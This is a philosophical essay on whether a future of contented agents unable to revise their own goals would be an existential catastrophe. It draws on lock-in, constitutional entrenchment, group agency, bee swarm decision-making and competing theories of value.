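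MacAskill prefers to aim for what he calls viatopia, a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks it would plausibly combine very low existential risk with many flourishing moral outlooks and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. The long reflection is one form it could take. Viatopia is less vulnerable to the criticism because it doesn't require everything else to wait, but it is much vaguer.

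### Would different starting points converge?

In the model, the civilization's starting point doesn't affect its eventual probability of having the right goals, because *p* does not appear in *q*/(*q* + *r*). This assumes, controversially, that reflection can lead to the right goals from any starting point. Finnveden and colleagues think it might, at least if there are objective moral truths. Institutions that took philosophy seriously would then behave similarly in the end, and only those that refused to investigate certain questions could lock in anything else.

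But reflection might also lead identical agents to different values. Two copies of the reflective cataloguer might set out to reconsider their lives, one starting with a century among musicians and the other with a century among monks. Each might end up content with its new values, approve of how it reached them, and conclude that the other had gone wrong. They might still disagree after reading all the same books, if what each read first affected what it found convincing later.

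Suppose reflection can lead to the right goals from only half of the wrong starting points. With the original figures, the long-run chance of having the right goals drops from 0.67 to 0.43, which is still better than making the starting goals permanent. If reflection can do this from only one wrong starting point in ten, the chance is 0.25, and making the starting goals permanent is better.

One of Finnveden and colleagues' precautions against drift is to give copies of a mind the same arguments in different orders. An institution afraid of change would treat disagreement among the copies as a sign of drift and a reason to stop asking the question. A reflective civilization could use the same test to find out how much its conclusions depended on the order, and disagreement would give it a reason to keep the question open. Agreement would be encouraging but not conclusive, since all the copies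 might share the same blind spot.

### Correction without moral facts

Anti-realists deny that there are objective facts about value. MacAskill suggests that an anti-realist can replace the idea of a correct moral view with the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. By that standard, she can still make mistakes. She may care about a cause only because she has the facts wrong, or hold two principles without noticing that they conflict.

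But there are many ways to idealize a person. She might learn every relevant fact, gain a more vivid imagination, or spend a thousand years debating with copies of herself, and she might end up with different preferences each time. A realist would choose the process most likely to find the truth, but an anti-realist can't, because she thinks there is no truth about value beyond what the process produces. If she chooses the process she likes best now, her current preference among processes is exempt from criticism. If she asks which process her ideal self would choose, she must already know which of her possible selves is ideal.

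An anti-realist may therefore have less reason to keep a civilization's goals open to revision. If she has firm convictions and doesn't expect different kinds of reflection to converge, she could sensibly prefer a future that preserved her values to a reflective one that might abandon everything she cares about for something she would find incomprehensible. However, most people's values are too vague and conflicting to preserve without much more thought. There are also goals that almost any idealized version of a person would reject, such as turning the whole universe into star catalogues, and a civilization that could revise its goals would be more likely to abandon them.

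The anti-realist's standard has the odd consequence that the fixed cataloguer is not mistaken by its own standard, because it would still want catalogues even if it knew every fact and had endless time to think. An anti-realist can still object that a future full of such agents is bad by her standards, but she can't say that the agents are missing something they would recognize if they could reflect.

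### Locking in the ability to revise

If openness is worth having, a civilization should try to keep it permanently. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They also mention Ord's suggestion that we might lock in only a principle of minimizing lock-in. But it is unclear whether the rule that protects openness should itself be open to revision. If people can repeal it, they may one day use that power to rule out revising anything else, but if they can't, they will have no way to correct the rule itself if it turns out to be a mistake.

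Constitutions can also make moral mistakes harder to correct. In 1861 the United States Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the subject. Congress hoped to prevent the Civil War, but too few states ratified the amendment for it to take effect. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong about slavery. Some modern constitutions also contain clauses that no majority can amend. Unlike the Corwin Amendment, Germany's clauses protect human dignity and democracy, and so preserve some of the means by which people correct mistakes.

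Suber, in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, calls a rule self-entrenched if it protects itself as well as something else, and gives the example "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended." If the sentence didn't mention itself, opponents of rule R could repeal the sentence and then repeal R.

Allowing people to amend the rules for making amendments creates its own logical difficulty. The Danish jurist Alf Ross, whose argument Suber discusses, considered a clause that makes an amendment valid if and only if it meets a certain condition. If people use the clause to replace that condition with another, the new clause contradicts the one that gives it authority. Ross concluded that such a clause can't lawfully authorize its own amendment. But countries have amended their amending clauses, and courts have usually accepted the result.

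Legal entrenchment has never been absolute, because it depends on people who are able to disobey. A nation that comes to hate an unamendable clause can ignore it, write a new constitution or revolt. Forethought describes a constitution that people could not escape in these ways. A dominant power would give an AGI the goal of enforcing the constitution and put loyal machines in charge of the army and the police. It would also reload the original AGI from time to time to check on its successors. Forethought compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means.

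A constitution of this kind could protect free reflection for a very long time. But it would have to specify who takes part, how they reach decisions and what counts as free reflection, and the founders could be wrong about any of these. Suppose they gave the vote only to humans and made that rule impossible to amend. If other minds turned out to deserve a vote, everyone might agree that the rule was unjust and still be unable to change it.

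No wording avoids the puzzle completely, but a rule that forbids only permanent decisions is much safer than one that protects a particular policy or a detailed procedure. People living under such a rule can keep a good policy for as long as they approve of it. They give up only the option of never having to check it again, which is worth little to anyone who can't be sure her goals are right.

Williams recommends sunset clauses, under which a policy lapses unless people who have lived under it choose to renew it. A civilization could apply the same idea to minds by letting nobody lock a goal for more than a century at a time. This would help an agent that can judge its goals but can't change them because of an outside lock, since it could reconsider them whenever the lock expired. It wouldn't help the fixed cataloguer, which would renew its goal each time without reconsidering it.

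## Must each agent be self-governing, or is it enough that the society is?

A person's visual system cannot revise its goals, and nobody minds. It detects edges, faces and movement, while the person can consider whether seeing is worthwhile and shut her eyes if she decides it isn't. A civilization might have a similar structure, in which many members have fixed goals but the whole can question what their work is for. It could then keep reconsidering moral questions even if many of its members could not.

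### Parts and members

The comparison works only if the members of a society are parts in the way that a visual system is. We can't tell from their jobs whether they are, because a module that schedules telescope time and a conscious, happy clerk who does nothing else could do identical work. Unlike the module, the clerk has moral status. Its life can go well or badly for it, and that life doesn't become self-governing just because the observatory is.

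*Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, by Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, quotes a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1978. The government of China gives a billion people two-way radios, and each person imitates one simple component of a brain, so that together they reproduce the workings of a human mind for an hour. Suppose that this mind can question its goals. Each person is then part of something self-governing, but spends the hour sending signals on cue. Reducing Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* points out that these people don't lose consciousness by taking part. If they had to do this for a lifetime, they would have grounds for complaint that a visual system doesn't have.

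Some theorists deny that a conscious being can have conscious parts. Schwitzgebel's *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* calls such rules anti-nesting principles. If such a principle held without exception, either the collective mind would never become conscious or a billion people would lose consciousness when it did. It is hard to believe that joining a radio network could make anyone lose consciousness.

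The visual system may be a less clear-cut case than it looks. *The Nesting Problem* (2020) raises the question of whether the visual cortex has its own stream of experience, and on what grounds anyone could rule this out. *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?* (2022) argues that there is a real possibility that ordinary adults contain conscious subjects who matter morally but aren't responsible for what the person does.

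Fischer and his co-authors set out an argument for such subjects. Some parts of the brain would be conscious if they operated alone, and whatever would be conscious alone is still conscious inside a larger mind. Suppose someone gives each of these premises a 5 per cent chance, and gives the same chance to the further claim that the whole brain divides into conscious groups of 10,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, enough for 8.6 million groups, so the expected number of conscious subjects in one head is

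1 + 0.05³ × 8,600,000 ≈ 1,076.

Fischer and colleagues put the chances much lower than that. On standard versions of functionalism, a state is conscious only if it has the right relations to the senses, other mental states and behaviour, and they think it highly unlikely that many groups of neurons meet this condition. They also point out that a conscious state need not feel good or bad.

Even a conscious visual system would probably have no claim to run its own affairs. Mogensen separates the part of morality that protects a being's welfare from the part that respects the authority of rational agents to direct their own lives, even imprudently. Many animals are owed protection of their welfare but have no such authority. The same is probably true of the fixed cataloguer when it comes to its final goal, since it has no judgement about that goal for anyone to respect. But its life still lacks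 whatever value self-governance would have added, however well its society governs itself.

### How a group can govern itself

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right, with judgements that cannot simply be inferred from those of their members. They draw on the theory of judgement aggregation, which studies how groups combine their members' answers to connected questions.

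Suppose three astronomers run a star survey. They agree that they should end it if and only if the catalogue is already good enough and the money would do more good elsewhere.

| | Is the catalogue good enough? | Would the money do more good elsewhere? | Should the survey end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

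Each astronomer is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the rule that all three accept. If the group votes only on the conclusion, the survey continues. If it votes on the two reasons and follows the results, the survey ends, although two of the three wanted it to continue. The same three people can therefore reach opposite judgements as a group, depending on the procedure they use.

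Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object that the formal axioms List and Pettit consider are not natural descriptions of group judgements or natural constraints on them. This weakens the general theory, but the astronomers still have to decide which of their majority judgements to give up, and in doing so they examine the group's judgements as well as their own.

A group could in principle govern itself even if none of its members did, just as a person can question things though no single neuron does. But the members' own goals must leave the group's goal open. In a society of clerks, each might want only to answer one kind of question truthfully and to carry out whatever the society decides. Their answers might together imply that star catalogues aren't worth making, and the clerks would stop making them, though none had ever considered whether they should. A society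 whose members had the fixed goal of cataloguing stars could reach the same conclusion but would keep making catalogues, because each member wants catalogues more than it wants to follow the society's conclusion. Bostrom's hired modules could also form a self-governing whole if their own goals left its goal open.

### What a swarm can and cannot revise

Honeybees show how well a group can choose without ever questioning its goal. When a large colony splits, the queen and about two-thirds of the workers leave to find a new home. List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2008), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, describe the several hundred scouts who look for one as a "search committee". A scout inspects a cavity, returns to the swarm and advertises the site with a waggle dance, which lasts longer the better she judges the site to be. Other scouts inspect the advertised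 sites, and the swarm leaves for a site once enough scouts support it.

Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested the method on a nearly treeless island off Maine, where bees have few natural nest sites. They offered each of five swarms one 40-litre box, which bees like, and four 15-litre boxes, which bees will accept if they must. Four swarms chose the large box. If the swarms had chosen at random, the chance of that result would have been 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8, or about 0.6 per cent. One swarm found a small box nearly four hours before the large one and still chose the large one. In the trial that failed, scouts hardly danced for the large box, and nobody knows why.

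Swarms also drop an option when it gets worse. In an earlier test, a swarm preferred a 40-litre box until the experimenters widened its entrance from 15 to 60 square centimetres. The scouts deserted the box, and within an hour the swarm took off towards a 15-litre box that it had almost ignored. A scout can also lose her commitment to a site that hasn't changed. According to *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, a scout may give a "stop-signal" to a bee dancing for a rival site, and a bee that receives several becomes uncommitted again.

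A swarm of bees compares sites, though hardly any of its members do. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* notes that most of the colony visits no site at all and most scouts visit only one.

But all this only helps a swarm choose a nest; it doesn't let the swarm revise what it wants in one. Seeley and Buhrman had no measure of a good site except the bees' own preferences, which the researchers assumed were adaptive. If a change in climate made large cavities deadly, longer dances for them would only make things worse. Natural selection might eventually correct the preference by killing the colonies that had it. A swarm is therefore a collective version of the hard-wired optimizer.

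### Joint authorship

Even if a society can revise its goals, as a swarm cannot, its members may have no share in doing so. Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, reject the idea that democracy is valuable because it makes a group agent called "The People" autonomous. That agent's will is by hypothesis distinct from the citizens' wills, so it is mysterious how its autonomy would serve their interests. The group's autonomy might matter for the group's own sake if the group were conscious. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that group consciousness is possible in principle, but List and several others reject this.

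Lovett and Zuehl instead locate the value in the citizens. On their account, citizens govern themselves when they are joint authors of what the state does, meaning that its actions express their shared intentions. Two people have a joint intention to paint a house blue if each aims for them to paint it together, plans to do a share that fits with the other's, and would do that share only if the other seemed likely to do enough to make it worthwhile. Both are authors of the result even though neither controls it.

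This also answers the complaint that one vote in 300 million is worth nothing. A citizen must have some causal influence to be an author, but Lovett and Zuehl deny that authorship is proportional to influence. It depends on how much the shared intention contributes, and an intention that millions share can contribute a great deal.

Their account excludes some groups whose members want the same thing, because joint authors need several options that they see as acceptable and importantly different. Privates and generals presumably shared the aim of liberating France in 1944, but the privates would have faced a court martial if they had organized an invasion of Belgium instead, so they had little self-rule.

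Cataloguers with fixed goals in a perfectly fair democracy would have joint intentions to map the sky. They could also be joint authors of decisions about telescopes, since they might find several designs acceptable. But they see no acceptable alternative to cataloguing, so their commitment to it, the most important fact about their society, would express their shared will without being something they had chosen. Giving them the vote would not make up for each agent's inability to revise its own goals.

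### Three arrangements

A civilization could let every agent examine and revise its own goals, give a small minority of such agents the power to amend everyone else's goals, or leave correction entirely to someone or something outside. How good each arrangement is depends on whether self-governance matters for its own sake or as a means of correcting mistakes.

| Arrangement | As a means of correcting mistakes | As a bearer of intrinsic value |
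|---|---|---|
| Every agent is reflective | Good, if agents think independently and can act together | Every life has it |
| A reflective minority can amend the rest | Possibly as good, while the minority stays informed, honest and in power | Only the minority's lives have it |
| Correction comes only from outside | Depends entirely on the outsider | No life inside has it |

A theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, which List and colleagues use to explain the bees' success, suggests why a minority of reflective agents might be enough to correct errors. If each member of a group is more likely than not to be right about a yes-or-no question, and their judgements are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about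 84 per cent of the time, and in a group of 1,001 about 99.9 per cent. Adding a trillion reflective agents to the larger group could improve its reliability by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The judgements do have to be independent. In the model that List and colleagues built, the chance that an idle scout will next find site *j* and dance for it is

*p*ⱼ = (1 − λ)πⱼ + λ*f*ⱼ,

where πⱼ is her chance of finding the site unaided, *f*ⱼ is the share of scouts already dancing for it, and λ is how far she follows the dancers. If πⱼ is 5 per cent and λ is 0.8, she has a 25 per cent chance of taking up a site that 30 per cent of the scouts are advertising, but only a 1 per cent chance if nobody is. That spreads news of good sites quickly. It does little harm as long as she inspects the site herself before deciding how long to dance. When the simulated bees copied dances without checking,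 they reached quick but mistaken decisions, and when they ignored one another, they took far too long. A reflective minority would similarly need members who told one another which moral questions to examine but didn't copy one another's answers.

The number of self-governing agents matters much more if self-governance is valuable in itself. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a good life is worth 10 without self-governance and 12 with it. If one agent in a thousand is self-governing, the average life is worth 10.002. Even if that minority corrected every moral mistake the civilization made, the other agents' lives would still lack the value that self-governance could have added.

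Lotteries for public office separate the two kinds of value in a similar way. Their supporters think that a randomly chosen legislature would study the issues properly and pass better laws than voters do. Lovett and Zuehl reply that the millions of people whose names weren't drawn would have no influence on those laws and so would not be their authors, even if they would have voted the same way had they been chosen.

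In the extreme case, a society's laws are corrected from outside. Lovett and Zuehl imagine a reliable deity who supplies an algorithm that produces perfectly just laws for current social conditions. They admit that a society as unjust as ours would have weighty reasons to replace its legislature with the algorithm, but they think it would lose something because nobody would write its laws any longer. They compare the algorithm to government by the "dead hand of the past", in which a constitution written by people long dead binds the living.

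Without the deity, outside correction also works poorly. A fixed program will enforce any mistakes built into it. Natural selection favors goals that spread, as it does in bees, whether or not they are good. A reflective overseer could do better, but it would be a minority governing from elsewhere, and it would probably know less about the lives it was changing than the agents living them. And a civilization that has settled everything within reach may have no outsider left to correct it.

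### Whether a reflective minority would last

Reflection puts a reflective minority at a competitive disadvantage to the rest of its society, so its wealth and its share of the population may keep shrinking. That need not matter if its power to amend goals doesn't depend on either. A few thousand judges can overrule a nation, but only while other people enforce their rulings, and in this society the enforcers would have fixed goals of their own.

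If the finality argument holds for them, the fixed cataloguers would want to disarm the minority before it decided against astronomy. The minority could avoid this by giving everyone else the single final goal of doing whatever the minority judges best. These agents would welcome each amendment, since it would tell them how to achieve what they already wanted. But they would obey just as gladly if the minority's judgement became corrupt.

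Condorcet's theorem assumes a common interest, and the scouts have one because they will live in the nest they choose. A ruling minority might not have to live with the goals it gives to others. Lovett and Zuehl describe small societies whose elders rule only while the community accepts them, and say that a dictator is usually much safer because subjects struggle to organize resistance. A majority with fixed goals would be in a worse position than the dictator's subjects, since it couldn't even come to disapprove of its rulers. An ordinary government can learn from discontent that something is wrong, but rulers who can amend their subjects' goals can remove the discontent and leave its cause in place. A minority that began with good intentions could do this in small steps, each of which made everyone happier.

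Even an honest minority may lack information that only the others have. Seeley and Buhrman removed any bee that danced for a site other than their boxes, and the swarms then chose among the boxes. A minority could lose information in the same way if nobody in some part of society could report a problem. If this made each of its 1,001 members right only 45 per cent of the time, their majority vote would be right less than 0.1 per cent of the time, and enlarging the minority would make it right even less often.

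Agents with fixed goals could still report a good deal. A cataloguer can tell the minority that its telescope is broken or that it feels lonely. But it can't say whether cataloguing is worth a whole life, and if nobody living that life can say, the minority has to guess.

One remedy would be to choose some cataloguers at random and make them reflective for a year. They could then tell the minority what their lives had been like and whether they wanted to go back. If most refused to go back, that would be some evidence that the other cataloguers were missing something. It wouldn't be conclusive, because an agent that had just acquired new goals might refuse simply to protect them.

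## Would the loss be large and permanent enough to be an existential catastrophe?

An existential catastrophe must be both drastic and permanent. A future of contented agents that cannot revise their own goals might not qualify, because the loss might be too small or the agents might one day recover what they lost.

There is no agreed threshold for how large the loss must be. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests counting an event if it is at least nearly as bad as humanity's premature extinction. Most of her other examples involve a massive fall in population or welfare, such as a nuclear war after which advanced technology never returns. But she allows that a large enough loss of some value other than welfare could count too, so the loss of self-governance could qualify even in a world where everyone is happy.

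MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles between extinction, which they set at 0, and the best feasible future, which they set at 1. If a guaranteed world of contented cataloguers is exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of the best future and a 20 per cent chance of extinction, it is worth 0.8. They add that it might be wrong to take such a gamble on other people's behalf, even if it is the better prospect.

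### Adding and multiplying

Let *H* stand for the happiness in a world and *A* for its autonomy, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Two simple ways to combine them are

*V* = 0.8*H* + 0.2*A*

*V* = *H* × *A*.

A perfectly happy world without autonomy has *H* = 1 and *A* = 0. If we add the two terms, this world loses 20 per cent of the possible value, which is serious but much less bad than extinction. If we multiply them, it loses all of the value, which is exactly as bad as extinction.

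The earlier example of a civilization that gets each of five factors 80 per cent right assumes that the factors multiply. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this rule with someone who has good health, money and friends but suffers from severe depression. Her life would be excellent without the depression, but her well-being may be closer to the average person's than to that of someone who has the same advantages and isn't depressed. Similarly, a future full of happy, varied beings could fall far short of the ideal if they were all engineered drones.

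In their toy model, each of the five factors is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, while the best 0.1% are worth at least 0.48.

But multiplying a world's value by zero when its agents have no autonomy has consequences that are hard to accept. If happiness can be negative, a world of fixed agents in constant agony scores zero, the same as a world of delighted ones. The rule also implies that a guaranteed happy world without autonomy is worse than a 1 per cent chance of the best future and a 99 per cent chance of extinction, and very few people would agree with that.

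A factor can also multiply the value of a life without its absence reducing that value to zero. In the earlier example, self-governance raised the value of a good life from 10 to 12, so a life without it keeps 83 per cent. The size of the loss therefore depends mostly on how much value remains when there is no autonomy at all, and the arguments for autonomy's intrinsic value don't provide a figure. They seem to me to support a noticeable loss much better than a total one.

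The loss could still be larger if other goods disappeared along with autonomy. For example, if competition filled the universe with copies of a few diligent minds, the lack of variety might halve the value of what remained. A world that would have kept 80 per cent of its value after losing autonomy would then keep only 40 per cent.

### What each moral theory implies

If the agents are as happy as they would otherwise have been, a hedonist must conclude that nothing of value is missing. She may even prefer the fixed world, because if reflection takes up 10 per cent of a society's resources, a society without it can support 11 per cent more happy agents. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if only experience matters, a future of rich, striving lives could be a tremendous waste of resources that might have supported blissful "happiness machines". Someone who uses the additive rule should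 also prefer the fixed world if reflection takes up more than a fifth of all resources, since the extra lives would then make up for what each life lacks.

Preference theorists must agree that nothing is missing, since the fixed cataloguers have what they want. But it is unclear how much value their satisfaction would have. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes the difficulty. If a new kind of being wants its own wonderful life far more than it would want ours, it might be getting more from its life than we get from ours, or it might just get less from a life like ours than we do.

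An objective-list theorist who includes autonomy on her list must conclude that a future without it lacks something good, but how much it lacks depends on what else is on the list. Happiness machines may have neither knowledge nor achievements, so their world could lack almost everything she values. The star-cataloguers understand physics, build telescopes and complete difficult projects, so she could regard their world as mostly good.

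A Kantian's answer depends on whether he accepts Kant's further claim that creation would be a desert without human beings. If he accepts it, and thinks that agents who cannot revise their goals are not relevantly like us, he must conclude that the loss is close to total, however happy those agents are. If he does not accept Kant's claim, he need not rank the two worlds at all.

### Excellent goals and mediocre ones

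So far we have assumed that fixed agents do as well as reflective ones in every other respect, which is true only if their goals are excellent. A civilization with mediocre goals might achieve a tenth of the value of the best possible future, which is more than MacAskill expects of humanity. If each life also loses a fifth of its value because the agents can't govern themselves, the civilization achieves 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%, of that value. Only two points of the 92-point shortfall come from the absence of self-governance as a good in itself.

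A fairer comparison is with what the civilization would have achieved if it had stayed open to revision, since it might never have found the right goals anyway. With the earlier illustrative figures, it has a 30 per cent chance of starting with the right goals, and the chance rises to about two-thirds if it can keep revising them. If wrong goals achieve a tenth of the possible value, the expected value in the long run is

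open: ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 0.1 = 0.70

fixed: 0.8 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30.

About four-fifths of the difference comes from losing the chance to correct the goals, and the hedonist has to count that part too. Even if she thinks self-governance is worthless in itself, locking in the goals lowers the expected value by her standards from 0.70 to 0.37, a drop of nearly half. She can call a future of happy agents a success only if their goals lead them to produce about as much happiness as they could. Star-cataloguers would produce much less, because they would spend most of their resources on telescopes.

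Competition seems unlikely to produce excellent goals. Assadi uses Allan Dafoe's term "value erosion" for the possibility that competition permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. He argues that this could happen even if the future still had some value, as long as it fell dramatically short of what was possible. The best future could be many times better than a good one, and it would be strange to assume that whatever wins a competition is always best. But he notes that evolution has already produced many good things, and he leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

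### Could the capacity come back?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, show a problem with requiring the loss to be permanent. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. It would be odd not to call this an existential catastrophe, since we have the same reasons to prevent it. But if we call it one and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent.

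They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose a civilization with an expected value of 0.70 becomes fixed on mediocre goals worth 0.08, but has a 5 per cent chance of recovering completely. Its expected value is now

0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.08 ≈ 0.11.

This counts as a catastrophe on their definition even if the civilization later recovers. They would call the recovery an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value.

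But their definition fits sudden events better than slow ones. If competition reduced the expected value of the future by 1 per cent each generation, that value would halve in 69 generations, although no single generation would lose a large fraction of it. The whole process would have to count as the catastrophe, and people living through it might never see a good moment to object.

We can't safely assume that self-governance would evolve again just because it has evolved at least once. Bostrom points out that however rarely intelligent life evolves, the beings who wonder about it will always find themselves on a planet where it did. We can therefore infer little from our own existence about how likely it was.

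The cataloguers would start out closer to being able to revise their goals than the first living things did, because they can already reason, use language and criticize their own plans. But if competition had removed that ability, it would probably keep removing it while conditions stayed the same. And if they copied themselves digitally and checked each copy for errors, selection might have no mutations to act on.

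Recovery would be easier if the civilization had kept some of its reflective minds in storage, or if its members could judge their goals and only an outside mechanism prevented them from changing them. But someone would still have to start the stored minds or switch off the mechanism, and the fixed cataloguers would have no motive to do so unless it helped them record more stars.

Aliens might also free the cataloguers from their fixed goals. In his Overcoming Bias post on lock-in, Hanson argues that even a power that dominated the Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years. If a civilization could otherwise last for a trillion years, a billion years of fixed goals would be only 0.1 per cent of that time. But the aliens might want the cataloguers' stars and not care about the cataloguers' moral development. They might also be unable to reach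 them, since MacAskill and Assadi think it plausible that whoever holds a star system could defend it even against an attacker with far more resources.

A future of agents that cannot revise their goals could therefore end without anyone recovering what was lost. I think the loss would probably be permanent if the agents controlled everything within reach and could copy themselves accurately. Its permanence would be much less certain if communities that could still reflect on their goals survived anywhere.

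### Futures in between

If a happy world without self-governance keeps 80 per cent of the possible value, it doesn't count as an existential catastrophe by Greaves's benchmark. But losing a fifth of the value of a future that could last for a trillion years might still be worse than every disaster in history combined.

The category can hide losses of this size. Bostrom once proposed a rule of thumb he called Maxipok: when acting for the impartial good, maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi object that this works only if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing we do can produce one in between. They split the effect of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we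 do, with *b* for doing nothing and *x* for the action. The gain is then

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

In their example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would also make civilization 5 per cent less valuable for ever. The net change in expected value is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, so the government would make things worse overall, although Maxipok implies that we should create it.

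A civilization could face a similar choice about self-governance. Suppose that building only agents with fixed, peaceful goals would raise the chance of survival from 80 to 90 per cent but lower the value of the future by a fifth. The expected value would fall from 0.80 to 0.72. If fixing the goals lowered the value by only a tenth, the expected value would rise slightly, to 0.81. The choice depends on the size of the loss, whether or not we call it existential.

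MacAskill and Assadi consider three defences of the two-class view, which have different implications for fixed agents. The first is that any reasonably good civilization will eventually develop into a near-best one. Agents with fixed goals couldn't do this by reflection, so they would probably end up in the lower class unless their goals were right from the start. The second is that value has an upper limit, which many futures would come close to. A vast, happy population might then be near the limit already, and the loss of autonomy would hardly matter. The third is that the best use of resources is perhaps a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. Star catalogues would then be close to worthless, and so would most of what reflective people might do instead.

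MacAskill and Assadi reject all three as grounds for the two-class view, partly because different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If reflective societies held 30 per cent of the galaxy and contented cataloguers held the rest, the additive rule would make the whole worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.86. Each increase in the reflective share would make the future slightly better, but no single increase would turn it from a catastrophe into a success.

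### The charge of parochialism

Hanson thinks we shouldn't judge our descendants by how closely they resemble us. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes our behaviour and that of our descendants, and argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He says people are now giving AIs human tendencies such as friendship, humour and respect for law, which AIs will pass on to the AIs they build. He concludes that AIs will be our descendants, and that natural selection doesn't favour creatures that fight their descendants for being strange. He compares the fear of AI to forbidding anyone to leave the Earth in case people living in space one day outnumber those who stayed.

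In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he adds that our descendants' values were always going to differ from ours. Cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He thinks people in the past would probably have voted against most of the changes that produced the modern world if they had understood what was coming.

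This is a reason to be cautious about calling the cataloguers' lives pointless, since a hunter-gatherer might have thought the same about accountancy. But natural selection would favour a cruel descendant as readily as a kind one, so what it favours is not a guide to what is good.

In a related argument, Hanson says we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make our values more Greek. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* that almost anyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. If we somehow created beings that wanted to maximize suffering, they would be glad we hadn't stopped the process that gave them that goal. He thinks a better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they didn't control our values. Aristotle might be, if someone could explain to him why slavery is wrong. But Hanson denies that reasoning had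 much to do with how values changed, so he can't easily claim the Greeks would approve. Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what later generations value.

Carlsmith's test is whether we would approve of a future after learning and thinking much more. By that test, the cataloguers' delight in their work is no evidence that their future is good, and nobody knows whether we would approve of it.

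Hanson's argument also supports fixed goals less than it may seem to. The subtitle of his Quillette essay calls for our artificial descendants to be free to "choose what they will become". They can't do that if their goals are fixed, whether by a cautious programmer or by a long competition.

He does expect competition to narrow what they choose. In *On Evolved Values*, he predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will know, directly and abstractly, that what they value is having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. But he thinks only a civilization-wide government that almost stopped change could prevent it, and that such a civilization would risk slowly rotting. More recently he has become less cheerful about cultural change, and *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying he can no longer stay loyal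 to his own culture's norms.

The charge of parochialism is a stronger objection to the view that self-governance is good in itself. That view is especially popular in societies that expect people to choose their own careers and spouses, and wiser beings might regard it as a local taste. But anyone who worries that our values are parochial has a strong reason to want later agents to be able to correct them. The cataloguers could not correct a parochial goal they had inherited from us or from whatever competition produced them.

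### Compared with extinction

Whether the fixed future is better than extinction depends on the agents' goals as well as the moral theory. In the table, "excellent" and "mediocre" are relative to each theory's standards, and the agents are happy in both cases.

| View | Fixed agents with excellent goals | Fixed agents with mediocre goals |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | As good as the best future, so far better than extinction | Better than extinction, but possibly far below the best |
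| Preference theorist | As good as the best future, so far better than extinction | Better than extinction, but possibly far below the best |
| Objective list, goods added | Somewhat worse than the best future, but far better than extinction | Better than extinction, but possibly far below the best |
| Objective list, goods multiplied to zero | No better than extinction | No better than extinction |
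| Kantian who accepts the "desert" claim | Close to extinction | Close to extinction |

The hedonist is right that a vast population of happy beings would be far better than an empty universe, and only an extreme theory implies otherwise. On most of these views, a civilization that had to choose between extinction and a future of contented cataloguers should choose the cataloguers.

Extinction is a poor benchmark for people who don't think it would be enormously bad. Greaves mentions views on which reducing suffering matters much more than increasing happiness, and others on which it is unclear whether failing to create future people is bad at all. Someone who holds such a view might think an empty universe is about as good as one full of contented agents with fixed goals, but still be horrified by a permanent tyranny.

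The fixed future could also be worse than extinction, even if every agent in charge of it were happy. The cataloguers might find that they could predict the behaviour of stars more accurately by experimenting on billions of conscious minds, who might suffer terribly. If the cataloguers' goal gave no weight to suffering, they would have no reason to stop, whereas extinction would have ended the experiments. MacAskill and Assadi argue that there is probably no limit to how bad a future can get, because a hellish world ten times as large seems about ten times as bad.
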